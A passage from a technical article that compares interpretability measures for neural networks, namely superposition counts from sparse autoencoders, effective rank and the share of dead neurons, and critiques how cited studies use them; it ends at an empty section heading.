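To check the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of Elhage and colleagues' toy models at different levels of sparsity, each compressing 20 features into 5 dimensions. They calculated a reference value for each model from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 units on the activations and calculated the measure without using the known features. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. A simpler measure, based on the sum of the squared weights, also worked well on the toy models' weights but failed on the SAEs' weights.

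This correlation is good evidence that the measure can rank small models by their degree of superposition. It is weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, because a measure that always gave double the true value would have the same correlation. The toy models also satisfy the assumption that features are directions whose contributions add up, which may not hold in a real network.

#### What the measure found

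Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to several other kinds of network, including small ones that learned three tasks involving combinations of bits. In these, dropout reduced F by up to half. They suggest that each feature was spread over several neurons, which let it survive the random deletions but left room for fewer features. If so, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have failed to learn some of the missing features.

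Transformers that reversed short sequences had about 12 effective features, and those that sorted them had about 10. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the reversal model from 45 dimensions, the superposition measure rose from about 0.3 towards 1. Compressing it further made the model fail instead of pushing the measure above 1. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since such tasks use the same features on most inputs.

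In one network that showed grokking on an arithmetic task, F fell sharply when the network began to generalise. In the language model Pythia-70M, F was highest in an early layer, where about 21,000 SAE units were active at least once. The paper gives F for this layer as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. The layer has 512 coordinates, so these values imply about 11 and 20 effective features per coordinate.

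The result most relevant to readability is that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, did not always lower F. F rose to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features. Earlier studies had found that adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret, and reduced superposition was a possible explanation. If adversarial training makes networks more readable in all these cases, reduced superposition cannot be the general reason. Bereska and colleagues did not measure readability, so the improvement could also be limited to the networks that lost features.

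#### Dependence on the autoencoder

F can't exceed the number of SAE units. The adversarial experiments used four units per neuron, so the superposition measure could not exceed 4, whatever the network represented. The Pythia SAEs had 64 units per coordinate, which sets a much higher limit.

Adding units can also raise the count by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. In the bit-combination tasks, F levelled off as the SAE grew if λ was at least 0.1, but kept rising at λ = 0.01. At λ = 10, the penalty was strong enough to suppress features entirely. Levelling off is reassuring, but whether it happens depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

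Units that reconstruct noise raise F, and features that the SAE misses lower it. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the same SAE settings for every network compared and not treating F as a literal count. A high evaluation score also need not mean that the SAE has learned the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

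### Low rank as a sign of redundancy

The singular values may still help show how a layer organises its information. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) look at how quickly the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix decline, approximating the k-th largest as proportional to k^α, where α is negative. A steep decline means that the activations vary mostly along a few directions, which they interpret as redundancy, whereas a layer with a slow decline uses more of the available space.

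For a layer with 1,000 directions that follows this rule exactly, the exponent determines the participation ratio:

| Exponent α | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 191 |
| −1 | 34 |
| −1.5 | 5.4 |

In practice the two measures can disagree, because Marshall and Kirchner estimate the exponent from the 10th through 50th eigenvalues. The fit excludes the nine largest eigenvalues, which often dominate the participation ratio.

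In an image-processing network, the exponent changed with depth. It was slightly below −1 in the early layers, higher in the middle layers, and at or below −1 in the last ones. Training with more dropout generally made the decline steeper. The proposed explanation is error correction, since a network that spreads each piece of information over several neurons can recover it when dropout deletes some of them.

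Such spreading would make neurons more polysemantic while lowering the effective rank, so a low rank would accompany neurons that are harder to read. But redundancy need not make neurons polysemantic. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents ten independent features. Each feature could have its own ten identical neurons, all monosemantic, or every feature could be spread over all 100 neurons. In both cases, the layer can have ten equal singular values and an effective rank of 10. Marshall and Kirchner inferred the kind of code from the spectrum and did not count the features each neuron responded to.

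They also compared descriptions of single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL with descriptions of random mixtures of neurons. One language model wrote each description and another used it to predict the activations. Descriptions of single neurons worked best in the early layers, became less accurate until about two thirds of the way through the network and then improved again. Random mixtures showed the opposite pattern. A layer whose neurons are hard to describe may therefore have other directions that are easier to describe. (The mixtures tested were the ten in each layer with the strongest peak activations, so they were not typical random directions.)

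### High rank as a result of mixing

Research on the brain suggests that neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of variables, can also raise the number of dimensions. Suppose that one on-off neuron represents whether a light is red and another whether a sound is loud, and that the four combinations are equally common. The centred effective rank is 2. Adding a neuron that is on when the light is red and the sound is loud, or when neither is true, raises it to 3. The added neuron is on equally often for red and other lights, and for loud and quiet sounds, so it has the lowest possible purity for either variable.

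The extra dimension is useful to later neurons. A linear readout of the first two neurons can divide the four combinations into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways, counting those that put everything in one group. It cannot separate the combinations in which the variables match from those in which they differ. Adding the third neuron makes all 16 possible. This gain depends on non-linear mixing, because a third neuron that only summed the activity of the other two would also be mixed but would not add a dimension.

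In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues found many neurons with non-linear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing memory tasks. The neurons' combined activity had a high dimension, which fell on trials where the monkeys made errors. In *Why neurons mix* (2016), Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argue that the high dimension allows simple readouts to produce many different responses to the same inputs. By this account, a rise in effective rank may mean that a network has become more flexible while its individual neurons have become harder to label. However, a neuron with non-linear mixed selectivity can still be easy to label if, for example, it responds when a light and a sound match.

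In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose the opposite connection for artificial networks that combine several kinds of data, such as images and sound. They argue that training tends to restrict weight updates to a few directions, which forces features from different sources to share neurons. On this theory, freeing more dimensions would make neurons more monosemantic.

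The argument concerns the rank of the updates, not the activations, so it does not directly contradict the work on mixed selectivity. Its central theorem also gives limited support to the conclusion. The theorem says that the distance between a group of weights and the low-rank solution is at most γ^(−1/n), where γ is the weights' degree of polysemanticity and n is the number of training steps. As n grows, this limit approaches 1 for every positive γ. After 1,000 steps it is 0.9993 for γ = 2 and 0.9977 for γ = 10, so it is barely lower for the more polysemantic weights.

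### The last layer of a classifier

The task can largely determine the effective rank of a classifier's last hidden layer. In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training examples. The activations for each class moved towards a single point, a change the paper calls neural collapse. With the overall mean subtracted, the class averages also approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes.

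These K averages add up to zero, so they span K − 1 dimensions. If the classes are equally common and the collapse is complete, all K − 1 singular values are equal and the centred effective rank is exactly K − 1. A ten-class classifier would therefore have an effective rank of 9 whether the layer had 50 neurons or 5,000. (The layer needs at least K − 1 dimensions for this arrangement, which most language models lack if every word in the vocabulary counts as a class.)

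The arrangement can have any orientation relative to the neurons, so an effective rank of 9 is compatible with neurons that respond to one class or to many. The arrangement also slightly resembles superposition, because three classes form a triangle in two dimensions, which gives each a capacity of 2/3, as in the table of plane arrangements. But each input belongs to only one class, so the interference that is a drawback of superposition never arises.

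If the collapse is incomplete, weak variation within classes can raise Roy and Vetterli's effective rank far above K − 1, as weak noise did in the earlier comparison of formulas. If further training removed only this variation, the effective rank would fall, but the arrangement of the class averages and their alignment with the neurons would stay the same.

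## Dead neurons and how they are counted

A neuron that never fires responds to no class and adds nothing to a layer's effective rank, so neither of the other two measures shows how many there are. The share of dead neurons measures this directly. It needs no labels and little computation, but it depends heavily on the cutoff and inputs a researcher chooses.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

A ReLU neuron computes z = w · x + b and outputs h = max(0, z). Gradient descent changes w and b in proportion to the gradients of the loss L, the quantity that training minimises:

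∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) × s × x

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂h) × s

Here s is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. If z is negative on every training input, both gradients are always zero and the neuron does not change. The gradients of its outgoing weights are also zero, because they are proportional to h.

One large gradient step can kill a neuron. Suppose a neuron has a single input x between 0 and 1, with w = 1 and b = 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. If ∂L/∂h is 4 on an example with x = 0.5, the step subtracts 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1 from w and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from b. Now w = 0 and b = −2, so z is −2 on every input and the neuron is dead. With a learning rate of 0.05, w would be 0.9 and b would be −0.2, and the neuron would still fire for any x above 0.22.

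Dead neurons sometimes recover. In a deeper layer, x depends on earlier layers that are still training, and a change there can make z positive again. Weight decay shrinks w and b by the same factor, which can't change the sign of z. But if weight decay applies only to w and b is positive, shrinking w eventually lets the neuron fire. Other methods don't use the gradient. In Leon's networks, a mechanism called homeostasis adjusts each neuron's threshold to move the share of inputs it fires on towards a target of 12%.

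### Four definitions

A neuron is dead under the strictest definition if its activation h is 0 on every input in a dataset. A looser definition requires only that its mean activation be below a cutoff.

Sokar and colleagues proposed a relative version in a 2023 study of reinforcement learning. Their score divides a neuron's mean absolute activation by the average of that quantity over the layer:

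sᵢ = mean |hᵢ| / (layer average of mean |h|)

A neuron is dormant if its score is at most a chosen threshold τ. For SAE units, researchers often set a minimum firing frequency instead, such as one input in 1,000.

The definitions can disagree even in a layer of four invented neurons, examined on 10,000 inputs:

| Neuron | Activation | Never fires | Mean below 0.01 | Dormant at τ = 0.025 | Fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
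|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 on half the inputs | no | no | no | no |
| Faint | 0.001 on every input | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rare | 10 on one input | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Silent | 0 on every input | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The faint and rare neurons have the same mean activation, but the rare neuron may determine the network's output on the one input that activates it, while the faint neuron is constant and so carries no information about any input. A neuron that output 5 on every input would also carry no information, yet all four definitions would count it as live.

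The dormancy score usefully stays the same if all the activations in a layer grow by the same factor, but it makes each neuron's status depend on the others. If the steady neuron's activation fell from 1 to 0.01, the scores of the faint and rare neurons would rise from 0.008 to 0.57, and they would no longer count as dormant even though their own activations hadn't changed. Rescaling a single neuron and compensating in the next layer, as in the discussion of effective rank, can also change its dormancy score, but not whether a ReLU neuron is exactly silent.

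Definitions that use firing frequency need a second cutoff for how large an activation must be to count as firing. Leon uses 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁷. A higher cutoff makes a neuron appear to fire less often, but it can also make the neuron easier to describe. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied an SAE unit that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens (words or parts of words) on which the unit was active at all. The share was 25% where the unit was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Ignoring the weak activations would make the unit look more specific to Arabic, but would also bring it closer to being counted as dead.

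### Smooth activation functions

Exact silence is a poor criterion for neurons with smooth activation functions. GELU, for example, outputs zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For negative z, the output approaches zero without reaching it:

| z | GELU output |
|---|---|
| −0.75 | −0.17 |
| −3 | −0.004 |
| −5 | −0.0000014 |

With a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ on the absolute activation, a GELU neuron counts as dead if its pre-activation z stays below about −4.1. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁷, z must stay below about −5.5. The function doesn't change abruptly at either point, and its gradient doesn't vanish below any threshold. At z = −3 the slope is about −0.012, so training can still change the neuron, though slowly. A ReLU neuron, by contrast, receives no gradient if it is silent on the whole training set.

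The count also depends on how the program treats negative activations. A neuron that outputs −0.17 on every input is dead if the program tests whether activations are at or below zero, but live if it tests whether their absolute values are near zero. Either way, the neuron only adds a constant to the next layer. A more meaningful test would replace each neuron's activation with its mean and measure the change in the network's loss, but this takes far more computation than counting.

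### Silence on a sample

Whichever cutoff a researcher chooses, the count describes a sample. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that it stays silent on N independent inputs is

(1 − p)^N ≈ exp(−pN)

| How often the neuron fires | Silent on 10,000 inputs | Silent on 100,000 | Silent on 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
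| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a layer has 1,000 neurons that each fire on one input in 100,000, about 905 of them will appear dead on a sample of 10,000 inputs, although all of them are live. When a neuron doesn't fire on any of N sampled inputs, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that it fires on fewer than about 3 in N inputs.

Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, which makes the problem worse, and the number of separate documents can matter more than the number of tokens. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data. A sample of 10,000 tokens drawn one by one would contain about 13 Arabic tokens, and would almost always contain at least one. If the sample instead consisted of ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 0.13% of documents were Arabic, it would contain no Arabic about 98.7% of the time.

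An unused neuron and a neuron for a rare feature that is missing from the sample both have a column of zeros in the activation matrix, so no statistic calculated from the matrix can distinguish them. Examining the weights sometimes helps. If every input to a first-layer neuron lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible pre-activation z is the bias b plus the sum of the positive weights. If that total is negative, the neuron cannot fire on any input. In deeper layers, such bounds are usually too loose to show whether a neuron can fire, but a researcher can still search for an artificial input that makes it fire.

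### Dead neurons in language models

In 2023, Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in OPT language models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models tended to have more dead neurons.

Many of the live neurons in the early layers responded to particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. A neuron that detects a sufficiently rare sequence would have been counted as dead too, so some of the apparent 70% may be specialised neurons. The OPT counts also can't be compared directly with counts for language models that use smooth activation functions, because those counts would depend on the cutoff chosen for calling a neuron dead.

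### Dead units in sparse autoencoders

In a large SAE, many of the units can die. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a unit as dead if it was silent on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Units in the SAE | Dead share | Live units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
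| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest SAE had by far the highest share of dead units, but it also had the most live units. Ranking the three SAEs from best to worst by dead share alone would give the opposite order to ranking them by the number of live units, which are the ones available to describe the model.

The share of dead units also depends on the training method. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, cite figures of up to 90% for SAEs trained without countermeasures and only 7% for OpenAI's 16-million-unit SAE, trained on GPT-4. One countermeasure is an extra loss term that gives dead units a gradient. Bricken and colleagues instead checked periodically for units that had stopped firing and reset their incoming weights to match inputs the SAE reconstructed badly. They found the number of live units and their firing frequencies extremely useful for guiding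 training, but they also relied on manual inspection, reconstruction error and toy models with known features.

#### How the threshold changes the count

Zhang and Wang's October 2026 evaluation covers more than 600 SAEs. On about 122,000 tokens, almost no units were completely silent in any of the seven SAE designs. When they instead counted a unit as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in 1,000, the average share of dead units was between 19% and 50%, depending on the SAE family.

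Under the looser definition, units that people understand well could easily count as dead. If Bricken and colleagues' Arabic unit fired on 60% of Arabic tokens, it would be active on about 0.096% of all tokens, just under the cutoff of one in 1,000.

Zhang and Wang used a smaller sample of about 12,000 tokens to study redundancy, which they measured by counting pairs of units that write to nearly the same direction. They removed some pairs that included a unit silent on this sample, reasoning that such a unit contributes nothing to the computation. In one design, this removed about half of all redundant pairs. But a unit that fires on one token in 100,000 has an 88% chance of being silent on 12,000 tokens and only about a 30% chance on the larger sample of 122,000. Since almost no units were silent on the larger sample, most of the silent units in the removed pairs probably fire rarely and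 are not dead.

They attribute many of the removed pairs to dead units whose directions had stayed close to their random starting values and matched by accident. This explanation is doubtful if those starting values were chosen independently. In 768 dimensions, the width of several of the models they studied, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Their redundancy threshold of 0.7 is almost 20 standard deviations from the mean of zero.

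#### A penalty that reduced dead units

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, reduced the number of dead units with a penalty intended to make units monosemantic. A unit's neuron embedding for an input is the list of products h₁w₁, h₂w₂ and so on, where each h is an activation the unit receives and each w is the corresponding weight. The unit sums these products before applying its bias and activation function, so the list shows which parts of the input made it fire. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of each new input and one calculated from a running average of earlier inputs that activated the unit, so it is small when the same parts of the input make the unit fire each time.

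Foote tested it on a network with 64 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, using an SAE with 512 units:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Units silent on every training image | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Units active on a given image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy lost when the SAE's output replaces the activations | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

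The number of dead units fell from about 122 to about 19, but the SAE became a worse description of the network. Foote did not investigate why fewer units were dead. The penalty applies only to active units, so it cannot revive a dead one directly. The lower sparsity may explain part of the drop, because units that fire on nearly four times as many images are less likely to stay inactive across a whole dataset. A comparison with an ordinary SAE that had the same share of active units would test this.

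It is also unclear whether the live units became easier to read. The mean distance between a unit's embeddings fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but the penalty minimises nearly the same quantity. A unit that copied one hidden neuron would have a distance of zero, even if that neuron mixed many features. Foote suggests only tentatively that the units became more interpretable and encourages readers to inspect them.

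#### Fewer dead units through duplication

An SAE can also keep more units alive by dividing one feature among several of them, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. They describe two units that write to similar directions (cosine 0.74) but fire in different contexts, one on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the units fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added either unit's direction to the model's activations, the same next word, "aim", became more likely.

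Neither unit is dead, and each has a fairly simple description. But a person who read only these descriptions would not learn that the two units have nearly the same effect. A penalty on dead units could encourage a network to split features in this way, because splitting gives more units something to respond to.

### Whether rarely firing units are easier to read

Zhang and Wang tested descriptions of SAE units with a method that could seem to favour rare units. A language model wrote a short description of each unit, then used it to rank three new passages by how strongly they would activate the unit. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang divided the units into quarters by dominance, which is a unit's average share of the SAE's total activity on an input.

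The description led to the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of units and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active units per batch of inputs. In these, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. These figures do not establish that units become easier to interpret as they get closer to never activating.

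But the least dominant quarter doesn't contain the rarest units, because Zhang and Wang kept only units that fired in at least 80 sequences, typically out of 1,600 (5%), to have enough passages for the test. If 0.13% of the sequences were in Arabic, the sample would contain about two, and a unit specific to Arabic would be excluded. The result is therefore evidence about more and less dominant units that fire often, not about rare or dead ones.

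Units that rarely fire also cause problems for simpler tests that check only whether a unit fires. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time. Someone who believed that the unit responded only to Socrates would then correctly predict that it fires on none of the tokens, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

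### What a high dead share implies for legibility

The share of dead neurons in a layer is weak evidence about the other neurons. Adding 1,000 neurons with large negative biases would raise the share without changing what any existing neuron does. A truly dead neuron is also easy to read by the definition of legibility used here, because anyone can predict that it will stay inactive.

Dead neurons reduce the number of neurons a person has to examine. If 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead, only 400 remain. The rank of the activation matrix then can't exceed 400, so neither can its effective rank. This limit has no effect if the activations would have occupied only 50 dimensions anyway.

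Having too few live neurons can also make those neurons harder to read. A layer with 1,000 live neurons could give each of 500 features its own neuron. With only 400 live neurons, either the layer drops at least 100 features or some neurons must respond to more than one.

An example from Bricken and colleagues shows why training may favour sharing a neuron between features. A network has to predict which of four equally common tokens comes next, and exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, indicates the answer. Its single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict that token with certainty, but otherwise it has to split its probability evenly among the other three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to split its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about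 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. With three live neurons, the network could use one each for A, B and C and represent D by leaving all three off, which would bring the loss close to zero without sharing. If two of those neurons died, sharing would give the lower loss.

This preference depends on the loss function. Bricken and colleagues note that with mean squared error, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions may have the same loss, and some distributions of feature importance favour the monosemantic one.

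Sharing also occurs when there are plenty of neurons, as in the chance overlaps that Lecomte and colleagues found, known as incidental polysemanticity. A simple calculation shows how often chance alone could cause it. If each of F features settles on one of n neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

F(F − 1) / (2n)

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is about 5, and the chance that no two features share one is below 1%. The layer would need almost 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of pairs down to one. So a layer can contain polysemantic neurons even if it has no dead neurons and ten times as many neurons as features.

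Dead neurons would increase this kind of sharing only if they died before the features settled on neurons. If 600 of the 1,000 neurons were dead from the start, the expected number of shared pairs would rise from 5 to about 12. If 600 neurons that no feature had chosen died later, the number would stay at 5. Two networks with the same final share of dead neurons could therefore differ in how many of their live neurons are polysemantic.

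Researchers often combine the share of dead units in an SAE with its sparsity and reconstruction error as a substitute for measuring monosemanticity. Zhang and Wang compared such a composite with their description test. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of units, but only 0.36 for all the units tested. Even for the dominant units, only one or two of the ten best configurations by the composite were also among the ten best by the description test. The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the dead share, and the description test covered only units that fired often.

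## Studies that report the measures together

Researchers in reinforcement learning and continual learning often report effective rank and the share of dead units together. They take a falling rank and a growing share of dead units as warnings that a network is losing its ability to learn. In one of Leon's grokking tasks, however, a low rank and a high share of dead units accompanied the fastest generalisation.

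### Rank and performance in reinforcement learning

A Q-network's training targets usually depend on its own earlier estimates of future reward, which is called bootstrapping. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* connects bootstrapping to a loss of rank. In networks trained on recorded play of Atari video games, the srank of the 512-unit last hidden layer often ended between 20 and 100, and scores generally fell as it dropped. In a small grid world where the correct values are known, linear readouts of the layer fitted those values less well as the rank dropped. The rank did not collapse when the targets came from the rewards that followed, without bootstrapping. Penalizing the singular values limited the collapse and improved Atari scores, although the penalty may change more than the rank.

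*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* tested the connection between effective rank and scores on a larger scale. Among networks trained with one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, those with a higher rank tended to score higher. When the researchers added other models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks whose rank had collapsed matched the best scores from the narrower comparison, and some with a high rank scored poorly.

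The activation function accounts for part of the difference. Across 256 configurations on two games, rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks but not in networks with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks above the median rank scored about 1.15 higher on a normalised scale than those below it, compared with 0.19 higher for tanh networks. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67 dimensions, but the increase did not reliably improve play.

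Dead units may explain why the activation function matters. The study describes three phases of training in ReLU networks. The rank first drops abruptly, sometimes to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour, without harming the score. The rank then rises as the network learns more complex behaviour. In some runs it later falls again, often to 1, and the score usually collapses too. The researchers attribute this late collapse to many dead ReLU units. They also list dead units among the hidden factors that may affect both rank and score, in which case the two could fall together without either causing the other. A single low rank measurement could come from either the harmless first phase or the late collapse.

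### Loss of plasticity in continual learning

Continual learning means training one network on a long sequence of tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on 2,000 tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. They call this decline loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it concerns how well the network learns the new task.

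To look for causes, the researchers used a sequence of 800 tasks that required less computation. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits after a new random rearrangement of the pixels. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units. Before each task, they ran 2,000 random images through it, counted the dead units, those that output zero for every image, and calculated Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Over the same period, the effective rank fell and the weights grew.

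A unit that is silent on the 2,000 sampled images could still fire on up to about 0.15% of inputs, or 90 of the 60,000 images in a task. The effective rank is probably an underestimate, because the sample had only as many images as there were units. But the sample size was the same before every task, so the trends are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

The remedies that Dohare and colleagues tried show that neither effective rank nor the share of dead neurons predicts plasticity by itself. Dropout stopped the effective rank from falling after about 200 tasks, but it did not improve accuracy over ordinary training. Only weight decay and a method that adds small random noise to weight decay gave higher accuracy after 800 tasks. Even with weight decay, the share of dead neurons grew. The researchers describe a falling rank as "not necessarily a problem", because a low-rank solution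 can suit the current task, but they are concerned that it makes a poor starting point for the next one.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes two ways a layer can lose dimensions: units can die or freeze, or they can become duplicates. In several architectures, the share of dead or duplicate units grew as training accuracy fell, and effective rank declined at the same time. Effective rank alone cannot distinguish dead units from duplicates, but reporting it with the share of dead units can. The earlier example of 100 neurons in ten groups of ten copies has an effective rank of 10 and no dead units. A layer of 100 independent units with equal variance also falls to an effective rank of 10 if 90 of them die, but its share of dead units is then 90%.

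The share of dead neurons can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead neurons decreased on an image task that grew from 5 classes to 100. The researchers explain that the evaluation images became more varied, so each neuron was more likely to be activated by at least one of them. The early tasks had also produced many dead neurons because the network overfitted to the few classes available. To account for both effects, the researchers compared the counts with those of a reset network on the same tasks.

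A network's ability to learn new tasks is different from its legibility. A freshly initialised network usually trains well and tends to have a high rank and few dead units, but its neurons compute random mixtures of the inputs, so a person would find little to describe. The layer with ten groups of ten copies might be a poor starting point for new tasks, yet a person could cover all its units with ten descriptions.

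### Mostly dead networks that generalise early

Leon reports all three kinds of measure for networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. In the parity task, where the label is the product of the first three of 40 numbers, a network without the added mechanisms fitted the training data perfectly at epoch 70 (70 passes through the data) but reached perfect test accuracy only at epoch 137. In the best cases, the mechanisms nearly eliminated this delay.

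Leon also measures how many neurons are enough to reproduce the network's decisions. The procedure ranks the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and adds them one at a time until their combined output has the same sign as the full network's on every example. The table gives averages over 20 runs for five combinations of mechanisms. The purity values include the correction for dead neurons described earlier, so they are estimates for the live neurons.

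| Mechanisms switched on | Epoch of perfect test accuracy | Dead share | Effective rank | Neurons enough for the decisions | Purity of live neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except inhibition and decorrelation | 17 | 83.3% | 7 | 7 | 0.57 |
| All except gain and threshold modulation | 17 | 55.9% | 12 | 9 | 0.61 |
| All except homeostasis and decorrelation | 35 | 26.8% | 7 | 7 | 0.76 |
| All except homeostasis and gain modulation | 36 | 29.4% | 13 | 24 | 0.67 |
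| Only homeostasis and gain modulation | 66 | 60.7% | 8 | 7 | 0.72 |

The first and third networks have the same effective rank and need equally few neurons, but one has about 167 live neurons and the other about 732. The share of dead neurons is therefore a poor measure of the size of the solution. It is also a poor measure of speed, since the slowest network in the table has a higher share of dead neurons than one of the fastest.

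Across the study, the fifteen fastest configurations had an average dead share of 71.3% and an effective rank of about 9. The fifteen slowest had almost no dead neurons and an effective rank of about 89. But all of the fastest used both homeostasis and structural plasticity (which removes weak connections), while none of the slowest used either. These two mechanisms, rather than the dead neurons, may explain the difference in speed. Leon argues that the network has compressed the computation into a few useful neurons, so the high dead share is not a failure of representation. The small number of neurons needed supports that reading, but it doesn't show that anyone could describe what those neurons do.

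#### What the live neurons do

In the fastest network, the average neuron was silent on 86.3% of inputs, and 83.3% of the neurons were silent on every input. The live neurons must therefore have been silent on only about 18% of inputs on average. The same calculation gives 34% for the third network, so the live neurons were less selective in the network that generalised sooner.

The reported mean specialization is 0.024, and dividing it by the share of neurons that are live gives a mean of about 0.14 for live neurons. If every live neuron had the mean purity of 0.57, their specialization would be below 0.02. Both means fit much better if about 15% of the live neurons, or 25 of them, responded to only one class and the rest responded equally to both, in which case the mean purity would describe neither group.

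Low purity would not make the remaining neurons hard to read. A small invented circuit shows why. Let s be the sum of the three relevant numbers, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Three ReLU neurons and a constant are enough to compute the label:

label = ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 1

| s | Combinations (of 8) | ReLU(s + 3) | ReLU(s + 1) | ReLU(s − 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
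| −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 |

The neurons have purities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1, but all three are equally easy to describe, since each one's activation is the amount by which the sum s exceeds a cutoff. If the eight combinations are equally common, the centred effective rank is about 2.2 and the participation ratio about 1.15. The output needs all three neurons, even though a participation ratio so close to 1 suggests that one dimension would be enough, because the label alternates as s increases and a straight-line function of s cannot match it.

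#### The noisy XOR task

Leon's noisy XOR task has four clusters of inputs, and purity refers to these clusters, so its minimum is 0.25 and the values are not directly comparable with those for parity. With every mechanism except threshold modulation switched on, 58.5% of the neurons were dead in the parity task, but none were dead in the XOR task, where mean purity was 0.86.

The tasks probably explain much of this contrast. A neuron that applies a cutoff to a weighted sum can pick out one cluster, because the cluster lies on one side of the others, but no such neuron can pick out all the inputs in a parity class. High purity in the XOR task may therefore mean only that the labels match what one neuron can easily compute.

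Other configurations show that no single pattern of values goes with generalisation in the XOR task. In the table, "full" means that every connection was available and "sparse" that 65% of the connections were removed:

| Mechanisms switched on | Connections | Dead share | Effective rank (of 400) | Purity | Step of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except threshold modulation | full | 0% | 76 | 0.86 | 2,503 |
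| Only gain modulation | full | 0% | 178 | 0.43 | never |
| All except gain modulation and decorrelation | sparse | 0% | 289 | 0.63 | 2,353 |
| All except homeostasis and inhibition | sparse | 5.1% | 79 | 0.43 | 4,122 |

The second and fourth networks had the same reported purity, but the second memorised its training examples without generalising, while the fourth eventually classified the test set perfectly. The third had almost four times the effective rank of the first but took about as long to generalise. Each step count averages only the runs that reached perfect accuracy. Leon concludes that successful generalisation in this task has no single representational signature.

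### Low rank in a model of financial markets

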